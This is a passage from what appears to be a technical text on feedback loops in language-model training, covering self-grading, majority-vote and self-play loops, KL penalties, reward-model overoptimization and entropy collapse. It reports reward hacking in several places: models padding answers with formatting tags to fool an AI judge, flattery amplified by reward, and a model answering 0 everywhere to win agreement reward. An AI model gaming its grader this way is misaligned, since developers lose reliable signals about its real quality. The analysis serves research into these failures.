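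In the height example, suppose individual heights scatter around the average with a standard deviation of 7 cm. The verifier has its own estimate of the average and accepts any height within 7 cm of it. If the model's estimate is lower than the verifier's, most of the rejected heights are low, so the average of the accepted heights moves up. After one generation, 29% of the distance between the two estimates remains. With a looser limit of 14 cm, 77% remains. Without a verifier, the gain is one, as it was earlier for purely synthetic data.

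The loop settles at the verifier's estimate, right or wrong. Suppose the first model is 2 cm too low and the verifier is 1 cm too high. With large samples and the 7 cm limit, the model's estimate moves from 2 cm too low to 0.1 cm too high, then to 0.75 cm and 0.93 cm too high, and finally to 1 cm too high. The first round removes nearly all of the error, but every later round makes the model worse, so a developer who tested only the first round would misjudge the tenth.

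Yi and colleagues prove the same for regression with many parameters. Apart from sampling noise, the model's distance from the verifier's centre shrinks by a constant factor each round. The noise fades if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster but doesn't change where it converges. Early rounds can improve the model even when the verifier is somewhat biased, because a first model trained on few examples has large random errors and selection reduces them.

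The researchers then trained an image generator on only 500 of the 60,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. In each round, they kept the 10% of generated images of each digit that a verifier rated most realistic. After 40 rounds, the distance between generated and real digits, measured by FID, was 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000. Retraining without a verifier badly degraded the images. The verifier that gave the best result had itself been trained on all 60,000 real digits, so most of the human data re-entered the loop through the verifier. With verifiers that had seen fewer real images, progress stopped earlier or reversed. In a second experiment, a small language model improved at summarizing news in the early rounds, then levelled off over the rest of the 15. The verifier in that experiment ranked summaries by their overlap with human-written ones.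 In both experiments, the verifier indirectly anchored the training to human data.

Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, study how strict such a check should be. They assume an unbiased verifier, so the only choices are how much error it tolerates and how much random variation the model puts into its answers. If the tolerance is small enough compared with the variation, the error inherited from the first model shrinks geometrically over repeated rounds. In the height example, tightening the limit from 7 cm to 3.5 cm lowers the gain from 0.29 to 0.08. But it also cuts the share of heights that pass from 68% to 38%, and fewer examples mean more sampling noise. A tighter check can therefore make the next model worse, especially when developers update only some of the parameters.

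Some variation in the answers helps for a similar reason. If a model gives almost the same answer every time, the verifier has little to choose between, and the accepted examples are mostly ones the model already fits well. Low-temperature sampling therefore has a drawback even in a loop with a perfect verifier, in addition to the amplification it causes in unfiltered loops.

### The gap between judging and answering

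An outside verifier is expensive, and for the hardest tasks there may be none better than the model itself. Developers can then have the model grade its own answers. This can only work if the model is better at recognizing a good answer than at producing one.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how well models meet this condition. They sampled 128 answers to each question, had the same model grade them, and kept those with good grades. The gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. If a model answers 50% of questions correctly and its kept answers are 54% correct, the gap is 4 percentage points. A strong model has less room to improve, so the researchers also computed a relative gap, the share of the shortfall from 100% accuracy that selection recovers, averaged over questions. The table gives their results for the Qwen-1.5 family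 on grade-school mathematics, with the model scoring each answer from 1 to 10 and keeping those with at least 8.

| Parameters | Accuracy before selection | Gap, in points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% |
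| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% |

The relative gap grows with model size, and Song and colleagues suggest that it rises in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute. The relative gap did not follow this trend in every family of instruction-tuned models, and the gap in points shows no such trend.

Both numbers describe a single round, so they don't give the loop gain. The researchers also repeated the process on models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar pace for every size, although larger models could correct a greater share of their mistakes in the first round. This suggests that the first round's improvement grows with capability but the loop gain doesn't. However, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the test was easy for the largest of them.

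Song and colleagues also had models grade each other. With the other model held fixed, a more capable judge widened the gap and a more capable generator narrowed it, because the better generator's remaining mistakes were harder to spot. So a developer who keeps the same judge while the generator improves loses damping with each generation.

The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions it was close to zero for models of all sizes, since a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognize it either. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution is far easier than finding one, only the largest models benefited. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and the solutions it selected were correct 17 percentage points more often. The 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing, presumably because it couldn't check the rules reliably.

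Repeated selection also narrowed the range of answers. After several rounds, a single answer was more likely to be right, but a large batch was less likely to contain a correct one. This loss disappeared when answers were checked against the true ones. It remained even when a 72-billion-parameter model judged a 7-billion-parameter model's answers, because the judge consistently accepted some wrong answers and the smaller model gave those more and more often.

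### Self-rewarding over several rounds

*Mind the Gap* measured self-grading on questions with known answers, while self-rewarding training applies it to open-ended requests. The model writes several answers to each request, scores them itself, and trains to prefer the high-scoring ones. The updated model then grades the next round. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) introduced the method with a 70-billion-parameter model. Ratings of the model's answers rose over successive rounds, except in mathematics and logic. The paper concludes that the training mainly helped the model use what it already knew.

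Since the answers and the grades come from the same parameters, the judge may drift towards accepting whatever the model now writes. Self-grades were already generous in Song and colleagues' tests, where the most common score was 10 out of 10 for every model examined. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tries to improve the judge along with the answers by having the model rate its own judgements and also training it on pairs of better and worse judgements.

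The table gives results from AlpacaEval 2, a test in which another model judges the answers against GPT-4 Turbo's. The percentages are win rates, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. The first two rows start from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 22.9%. The last row comes from *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), which used a different starting model of the same size.

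| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Meta-rewarding | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
| Self-judging, same requests every round | 20.3% | 21.8% | 16.9% | not run |

Plain self-rewarding gained about four points in each of the first three rounds but only 0.6 in the fourth. Meta-rewarding, which also trains the judge, still gained 4.0 in the fourth round. So part of the flattening came from the judge, although four rounds are too few to tell whether meta-rewarding would have flattened later. Meta-rewarding also had outside help, including human-ranked answers for the judge's initial training and 5,000 requests per round from an existing set.

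In the last row, the third round more than undid the gain of the second. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* suggests that reusing the same set of requests may be a cause. Even without a supplied answer, a new request is a small outside input, because it exposes behaviour that the last round didn't train.

Another remedy is to use more than one version of the model. Preference training needs a contrast between a chosen answer and a rejected one, and the contrast shrinks if both come from a model that is improving. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) takes the rejected answers from a past version and the chosen ones from a future version trained for this purpose. Its best win rate was 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding in the same setting. Several of these methods got past the first plateau by changing the comparison while keeping the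 same underlying model, which suggests that the plateau was not the limit of the model's own knowledge.

### Majority votes

For questions with a short final answer, the developer can sample many answers to the same question, treat the most common one as correct, and reward the model for giving it, without having the model grade anything. This works when the model gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one.

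Majority voting strongly amplifies small differences. If one of two possible answers has a probability of 51%, it wins a vote among 15 samples 53.1% of the time, which multiplies its lead over an even split by about 3.1. Training on the winners would push the gain above one even if synthetic data made up only a third of the total. The arithmetic is the same when the leading answer is wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, training on the majority answer drives its probability to one whether that answer is right or wrong.

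*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) predicts that training a model on the answer its samples vote for will keep helping as long as the vote is more accurate than a single answer. But training also makes the samples agree, and once they always agree, the vote is no more accurate than a single answer. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compares training on voted answers with training on true ones. Agreement among the samples rose much faster with voted answers, without a matching rise in accuracy.

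In the extreme case, the model stops answering the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that, after 846 training steps, gave the final answer 0 to both a problem about dissolving sugar and one about a spinning wheel, even though its working contained the correct results. Because all its samples agreed on 0, the model received full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports sharp declines in three models under plain voting, which it avoided by checking answers against those to a rephrased version of the question. This check catches wrong answers that depend on the exact wording, but not misunderstandings that affect both versions. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes more generally that safeguards for voting reduce the model's tendency to confirm its own mistakes, but the reward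 still comes from its own answers.

Given all this, majority voting works surprisingly well. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step adds up the changes computed from hundreds of questions and applies the total to parameters that all the questions share. At ordinary batch sizes, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in its answer. Errors that differ from question to question mostly cancel, while whatever is right about the labels moves the parameters in a common direction. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong for 76 questions, yet the update made the model more likely to answer 82% of them correctly.

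The effect of errors on training depends on whether they resemble each other. When Wilson and colleagues randomly reversed 20% of the true labels, the training update still pointed in the right direction. When they reversed the same share according to the length of the answers, agreement with the correct direction fell to 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect. At 31% it was negative, so the update would have made the model worse. Answering 0 to every question is the extreme case of a shared error. A few outside checks aimed at an error that recurs across many questions may therefore do more good than many checks of isolated mistakes.

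The cancellation isn't complete. Over nine training steps, the errors from voting built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would have. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on 500 mathematics problems rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voted labels and to 84.5% with true labels. The two runs saw the same questions in the same order, so the labels account for the difference. Both runs were short, and the researchers did not analyze the later period, when the answers under voted labels became much more random.

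### Self-play over ten rounds

Voting still needs questions, and R-Zero, a method from 2025, has the model write those too. It starts with two copies of one model, a questioner and a solver. The questioner earns reward for questions that split the solver's answers evenly, which should mean the questions are hard but within the solver's reach. The solver then trains on its own majority answers to those questions, and the cycle repeats. All the data used to train the two copies are synthetic.

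In the clearest test of how long this can last, *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds on a 4-billion-parameter model. The model's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 46.2 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell to 34.6 by the tenth.

Much of the trouble was in the questions. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, examine samples from each round. It found that 76.5% of the questions were valid in the first round but only 39.5% in the fifth, and the rest had missing conditions or contradictions. R-Zero filters its questions before training, keeping those on which the solver's answers agree to an intermediate degree. Only 27.6% of the questions that passed this filter in round five were valid. From these figures, an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one, probably because the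 solver's answers vary on ambiguous questions just as they do on difficult ones. This is the amplification described at the start of the section, measured in a real loop, and nothing offset it because all the training data was synthetic.

To test whether invalid questions did harm, the researchers trained the solver on a set of 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and separately on the same set after GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired the invalid ones. The solver's final score was 46.5 with the original set and 49.9 with the repaired set.

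The questions also became repetitive. The five most common types made up 17% of the training questions in the first round and 69% in the fifth. R-Zero penalizes repetition, but it compares wording, so one type of question phrased in different ways counted as 22 separate groups. By the tenth round, the majority answer was correct only 2% of the time, even on valid questions.

Li and colleagues' own method, R-Quest, adds two checks. Before self-play begins, the solver is trained to reject invalid questions, using labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of those examples are repeated as a tenth of the training in each later round. An unchanged copy of the original model looks for questions that repeat the same task in different words. With both checks, the score reached its highest value, 51.9, in round ten. Without the validity check, the model still collapsed in the later rounds. When only the repetition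 check was removed, its score declined slightly but stayed above the starting score.

In this case, freezing the validity judge as well, to prevent drift, lowered the best score over five rounds from 51.6 to 49.9. The judge that kept training became better at telling valid from invalid questions, with accuracy rising from 65% to 73% over ten rounds. Wilson and colleagues found something similar with voting, where labels from a frozen copy of the starting model were nearly as accurate as current ones but much less useful for training. A frozen judge avoids picking up the model's new mistakes but also falls behind its new abilities. R-Quest compromises by letting the judge change while repeatedly training it on fixed outside examples.

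Other self-play systems level off without getting worse, or are still improving when the experiment ends. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains models to search for information, made most of its progress within about 50 training steps, and later rounds added little or nothing. *MM-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to questions about images. One of its models improved on visual mathematics from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds, and average accuracy was still rising after five. R-Zero began to decline after its third round, so five rounds without a decline are encouraging but only weak evidence that MM-Zero won't decline later.

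### Why the gains stop

These curves have two possible explanations. Self-improvement may limit itself, because the model can only use its existing ability to judge answers to produce better ones, and progress stops once the gap between judging and answering closes. Or the loops may stop early because their verifiers are poor, in which case better checks would keep them going.

The evidence fits both explanations, for different parts of the curves. Using up the gap can explain why a model stops improving, but not why R-Zero ended 11.6 points below its starting score. That drop requires errors that grow from round to round, and the comparison with R-Quest shows that better checks prevented them. R-Quest still flattened out, however. It scored above 49.1 after its first round, at least 2.9 points more than the original model, and the next nine rounds together added less than the first round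 had.

A small model shows what it would take for the gains to continue. Suppose each round brings the model up to the accuracy of its own selected answers, and let q be the number of points by which the accuracy of selected answers rises for each point of improvement in ordinary ones. Then

next gap = q × present gap

so q is the loop gain, and the total improvement is the first gap divided by 1 − q. If a gap of four points shrinks to half a point in three rounds, q is about 0.5 and the model can gain eight points in all. To reach unity gain, every point of progress in answering would have to bring a full point of progress in what the model can select.

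A better verifier enlarges the first gap, which raises the total in proportion, and may also raise q. Only a higher q could turn a self-limiting loop into one that sustains itself. Song and colleagues found that the gap closed at a similar pace in models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, which suggests that q didn't rise much with scale. On a fixed set of questions, q can't stay at one forever because accuracy can't exceed 100%. A self-sustaining loop would also need a supply of harder questions that still make sense and have answers it can check, and R-Zero failed to provide them.

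Mathematics with a proof checker and programming with good tests come closest to meeting these conditions. The check doesn't weaken as the model improves, and the model can train on any solution it finds even once in many attempts. The gap closes only when the model solves each available problem either every time or never. The checker only judges solutions, so somebody or something still has to choose problems worth solving. In September 2026 the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* named the quality of feedback as a central constraint and concluded that existing studies do not establish self-improvement that reliably speeds up. The largest models in the experiments above had about 70 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier, so q could be higher in the much stronger models of late 2026.

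## KL penalties and other limits on how far training moves a model

Self-grading and majority voting can reward a model for its own mistakes. Human raters and the reward models that imitate them also make errors, and reinforcement learning makes whatever they overrate more common. A standard protection is to penalize the model during training for moving away from an earlier version of itself.

### How the penalty changes probabilities

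The charge is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a trained model P and a reference model Q,

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

where x runs over all possible answers. This is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become. Identical models have a divergence of zero. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. At 10 nats, the model's answers are typically about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely as under the reference. That is less drastic than it sounds because, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, any particular long answer has an extremely small probability anyway.

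Training then maximizes

expected reward − β × KL

where β is the price per nat. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, give the exact solution:

new probability = reference probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Each extra unit of reward therefore multiplies an answer's odds by e^(1/β).

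Suppose the reference model gives a flattering answer with probability 0.10, flattery gets one more unit of reward than a plain answer, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of 1 to 9 by e², or 7.4, which raises the probability to about 0.45. The divergence is 0.41 nats, so the penalty is 0.20 units of reward. Raising the probability to 0.86 would add another 0.41 units of expected reward but 0.59 units of penalty, so training stops at 0.45.

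### Fixed and moving references

If developers keep the same reference, further rounds of training leave the probability at 0.45, because the solution depends only on the reference and the reward. If they reset the reference to the latest model after each round, the odds grow by a factor of 7.4 every time.

| Round | Fixed reference, β = 0.5 | Reset every round, β = 0.5 | Reset every round, β = 2 |
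|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 15% |
| 2 | 45% | 86% | 23% |
| 3 | 45% | 98% | 33% |
| 4 | 45% | 99.7% | 45% |
| 8 | 45% | over 99.9% | 86% |
| 12 | 45% | over 99.9% | 98% |

With resets, a model trained under a penalty four times as strong takes four times as many rounds to reach the same place. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that after t resets, the exponent is t × reward/β. Resetting the reference therefore lets the penalty slow the drift but not limit how far it goes, as a fixed reference would.

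A reference that stays fixed during one training run can still move between generations. It is usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, so a new model normally brings a new reference. If a share s of the fine-tuning answers came from the previous model, the new reference inherits some of that model's flattery. While the habit is rare,

gain = s × e^(r/β)

where r is the reward advantage. This is the earlier rule for selection, amplification times synthetic share, with e^(r/β) as the amplification. At β = 0.5, the gain reaches one when only 14% of the fine-tuning answers are synthetic. At β = 2, it takes 61%. If half the answers are synthetic and the rest are human answers with 10% flattery, the habit settles at 88% in the first case and 28% in the second. A higher β therefore does lower the loop gain, but the penalty fully cancels inherited drift only if the reference itself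 contains none.

### A feedback controller for β

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. The reward model learned from people picking the best of four continuations. Without a KL penalty, training on a simulated version of the cheerful task produced strings of repeated and broken words. The penalty also kept the stories on topic, which the raters' style instructions didn't cover.

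Runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference, so for some experiments the researchers adjusted β automatically:

error = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, cut off at ±0.2

next β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

This is a feedback controller. When the model drifts past the target KL divergence, β, the weight on the KL penalty, goes up. The target was 6 nats for descriptive stories and 10 for cheerful ones. The cut-off limits each change in β to 2%, so doubling it takes about 35 updates. A slow controller makes sense because the model needs time to respond to a new β, and a fast one could overshoot.

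The controller keeps the distance steady, but the direction in which the model moves depends on the reward. During one run, a coding bug reversed the reward while the penalty still pulled the model towards natural language. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only fluent, sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

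### Over-optimizing a reward model

The main purpose of the penalty is to keep the model where the reward model is accurate. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as the model moves further away. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the "true" scores. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 comparisons labeled by the large one. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers.

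In both cases the true score first rose and then fell while the imitation's score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence and a and b for fitted constants, the true score followed

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

All the improvement is gone when the divergence reaches four times its value at the peak on the first curve, and 7.4 times on the second. The researchers chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions then fitted results up to n = 60,000.

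Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better true scores. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion, but its true score peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between imitated and true scores. In this experiment, a more capable model didn't exploit its grader any faster. But two sizes are weak evidence, and both models are very small by 2026 standards.

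Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the true score at any given divergence stayed the same. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping earlier would, which suggests that it limits the drift without improving its direction. They warned that the result might be sensitive to the training settings.

Later work has extended the curve and qualified the finding about the penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the overoptimization curve from reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, so removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization.

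*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of regularization on Qwen 2.5 models. The first row of the table gives win rates against reference answers, and the others give accuracy on grade-school mathematics.

| Task and grader | Parameters | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
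|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, exact check | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, exact check | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Mathematics, AI judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

In the first row, the researchers used each run's win rate during training to decide when to stop it early. The KL penalty still added 8.6 points, so in this setting it did more than shorten the run. The penalty helped most with the AI judge. Training against such a judge without any penalty ended in near-total failure. In a run with a smaller model, the judge's scores rose sharply as the model filled its answers with brackets and formatting tags. With an exact check, the KL penalty made little difference to the larger model and lowered the smaller model's score by eight points.

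The gradient penalty in the last column does not use a reference model. It penalizes steepness, meaning how sharply the reward changes when the parameters move a little. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploitable errors tend to form narrow peaks in the reward, so training that avoids steep regions will mostly miss them. The penalty lowers the gain for this class of errors but does not limit how far the model moves, and they acknowledge that it could favour broad, flat errors.

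### When the penalty fails

A KL penalty increases with the change in a model's output probabilities, but a tiny change in those probabilities can produce an enormous change in reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this makes the penalty ineffective when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, which means that extreme errors are rare but their probability falls more slowly than exponentially with their size.

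Suppose the reward model overrates an answer by more than t with probability 1/t². A model that raises this probability to 10/t increases its average reward by at least 10, whatever the value of t. At t = 1,000, it gives such answers 1% of the time, and the KL divergence is 0.08 nats. At t = 1,000,000, it gives them once in 100,000 answers, and the divergence is 0.00015 nats. Raising the penalty weight β doesn't help, because the model can always move to rarer and more overrated answers until the penalty is negligible. Its other answers barely change, so the average reward rises sharply while the true quality doesn't improve.

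This strategy doesn't work when errors are light-tailed. If the probability of an error above t is e^(−t), the same increase in reward requires a KL divergence of nearly 10 nats at t = 1,000, and a larger t doesn't reduce it. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are also independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises true quality without limit. They acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent.

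Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the other with 7 billion parameters. The scores of tens of thousands of sampled texts looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They then searched for texts with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring text they found in 1% of answers would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The strategy would have worked poorly on these reward models, but they caution that future ones may have heavier tails.

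A controller that holds the KL at a target doesn't solve the problem either. Kwa and colleagues expect that the model would give up ordinary quality for more extreme exploits, since both use up the permitted KL.

A KL penalty limits how much training can amplify an answer if the reward is bounded and the reference model is fixed. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, as with a simple right-or-wrong check, no answer's odds can grow by more than a factor of e^(1/β) relative to the reference, where β is the weight of the penalty. At β = 0.5 the limit is 7.4, so a wrong answer that the check accepts can still become up to 7.4 times as likely. Both conditions are necessary, because each reset of the reference to the current model would multiply the limit by the same factor, and an unbounded reward would remove the limit.

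### Why developers drop or reset the penalty

Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of open models, left out the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. Ackermann and colleagues' results support dropping the penalty where the check is hard to exploit. Without the penalty, any damping of rewarded errors has to come from the check.

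Other developers keep the penalty but reset the reference model. According to Huang and colleagues, the training methods behind DeepSeek's models, ProRL and the Kimi models all do this in some form. In their theory, getting close to the highest possible reward with a fixed reference requires a weak penalty. Training can then go through a long stage in which the average reward rises while a second-best answer almost entirely replaces the best one. After that, the model hardly ever samples the best answer, so it can't learn from it. In their example, the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six, yet the number of training steps needed grows exponentially as the target approaches the maximum reward. With a strong penalty and regular resets, the number grows only as a power of the accuracy demanded.

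Developers reset the reference to let the model move further than a fixed reference would allow. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026), which trains models to reason in other languages, resets it late in training because by then the model has to reason almost entirely in the new language, and the old reference no longer suits the task. Performance fell substantially when the researchers removed both the reset and the penalty.

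Resets can also change where the model ends up, which the simple formula doesn't capture. In theory, five rounds with resets give the same result as one round with a fifth of the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, again with a larger reward model standing in for human raters. Resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed penalty, however weak, came close. The slower route seems to pass through regions where the reward model is more accurate, so slowing the drift can reduce errors within a run even without a fixed reference. On instruction-following, the advantage mostly disappeared, and the largest model tested did better with a fixed reference (52.8% against 49.2%).

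A compromise is to penalize some changes and not others. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the model with a frozen reference only among correct answers. Suppose the reference solves a problem 20% of the time, using two valid methods equally often. The model can raise its success rate to 90% without penalty if it keeps using both methods equally, but it is penalized if it abandons one. The penalty pulls the model back toward the reference's mix of correct solutions, but it does not discourage wrong answers that the check accepts.

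### Staying close without a penalty

Dropping the penalty might matter less than the theory suggests, because reinforcement learning tends to keep a model near its starting point anyway. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning, using a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, and dozens with supervised fine-tuning, then tested them all on unrelated older skills. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had kept much more of their earlier ability.

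The KL divergence from the starting model, measured only on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It explained 96% of the variation in a small experiment with images of digits and 71% in the language models. Reinforcement learning moved the models less because it trains on answers they already give with some probability, whereas supervised examples can come from any source. To check this explanation, the researchers changed one part of the training method at a time. Models trained only on their own correct answers kept old skills about as well as those trained with full reinforcement learning, while models trained on good and bad answers from other sources forgot about as much as those given ordinary supervised training. The researchers also proved, for a simplified case, that among all solutions that earn full reward, reinforcement learning converges to the one with the smallest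 KL divergence from the starting model.

Training favours the nearest solution only among those that earn full reward. If only flattering answers earn full reward, the nearest solution is to flatter all the time, which is 2.3 nats away from the reference in the worked example. Staying close damps side effects that don't change the reward, such as the loss of an old skill, but not behaviour that raises it, including a general habit of pleasing the grader. Each generation also starts from the latest model, so over several generations the effect is friction. Shenfeld and colleagues tested only models of moderate size and leave open whether the pattern holds for the largest.

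### Clipping and weight decay

Clipping limits how far each update moves the model, which slows drift, but the reward still determines the long-run outcome. Common methods such as PPO and GRPO compare the new probability of each piece of text with its probability under the model that generated it, and stop rewarding an increase beyond a set ratio. With a limit of 20% per update, a habit present in 1% of answers could still pass 50% after 22 updates, because each update measures the ratio from the latest model.

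Clipping may still be a useful complement to the KL penalty, though it doesn't replace it. Gao and colleagues noticed that PPO's built-in limit on moving away from a recent model seemed to reduce over-optimization more than an explicit penalty for moving away from the original one, but they could not explain why. In the analysis by Huang and colleagues, clipping mainly reduces the amount of data training needs, by preventing a few answers with large probability ratios from dominating an update.

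Clipping can also cause drift. An upper limit of 20% lets a word with a probability of 50% rise to 60% but a word at 1% rise only to 1.2%. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that the upper limit narrows the model's choices and the lower limit makes them more varied. In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's choices narrowed steadily under clipped training even though its rewards were random and gave it nothing to learn. In the basic equation, this narrowing adds to u, the error that every generation introduces.

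Weight decay shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step. It acts like a spring that pulls towards zero, where there is no working model, rather than towards a trusted reference. During reinforcement learning the pull is also very weak. At the learning rate of 0.000003 that Ackermann and colleagues used with the KL penalty, a decay setting of 0.1 would shrink an otherwise unchanged parameter by 0.03% over 1,000 steps. Distance between parameters is also a poor measure of drift in behaviour. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment with digits, measures of parameter change explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96% for KL divergence. Weight decay may slow drift slightly, but this indirect evidence gives little reason to rely on it to keep a model near its reference.

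### Falling entropy and flattening reward

Like the selection of training data, reinforcement learning uses up the variety it learns from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes this as a feedback loop. Training makes successful answers more likely, which lowers the entropy of the model's outputs. The model then tries fewer alternatives and finds fewer new successes, so training reinforces an even narrower set of answers, until the model is confident and no longer learns.

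Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured how this limits performance. Across many runs without any measure to preserve entropy, performance R and entropy H followed

R = −a × e^H + b

with a and b fitted to the data. When the entropy reaches zero, performance can't rise above b − a. For a run that starts at an entropy of 1, the formula implies that 62% of the possible improvement has arrived by the time the entropy has halved, and 94% by the time it is down to 0.1. This is saturation in a capability loop, and developers can estimate the ceiling before training reaches it.

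Entropy falls when training strengthens choices that were already likely, and rises when it strengthens rare ones. Most successful choices were already likely, so on balance entropy falls. The experiment with random rewards shows that lower entropy isn't an improvement in itself. Lower entropy also makes a model's confidence less informative. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the models whose entropy fell furthest were the worst calibrated.

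Sampling at a higher temperature delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it, according to work that *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reviews. An entropy bonus, another obvious remedy, rewards the model directly for variety. It also pulls the model toward random choice, because it is mathematically a KL penalty whose reference gives every answer the same probability. With two possible answers and a bonus weight of 0.5, the probability of the flattering answer would end up at 88% from any starting point. If the reward didn't distinguish the two answers, the bonus would raise that probability from 10% to 50%.

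Cui and colleagues instead restrained only the small fraction of word choices responsible for most of the loss of entropy. One of their methods, KL-Cov, applies a KL penalty to these choices alone. According to the formula in *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), the penalty is measured against the model that produced the latest batch of answers, so it too slows the drift without tying the model to a fixed reference. Once entropy had levelled off under ordinary training, it was still more than ten times higher under KL-Cov. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the training software, lists average gains over ordinary training on seven mathematics tests of 2.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter model.

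The predicted ceiling therefore depends on both the training method and the model. Slower narrowing damps an error loop, but it prolongs improvement in a capability loop by delaying saturation. In this comparison, the larger model benefited more.

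## Traits passed from one model generation to the next

Selection and reward can make a habit more common within one model, but the habit lasts only if enough of it reaches the next. It has four routes. The old model may write data for the new one, grade its answers or design its training tasks, and the new model may also learn from public text about AI. For a trait that is still rare,

gain = transfer × amplification

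where transfer is the share of the trait that the new model picks up from the old one, and amplification is the factor by which the new model's own training then multiplies it. If only a third of a trait gets through, later training has to triple it to reach unity gain. Researchers have mostly measured the two factors in separate experiments.

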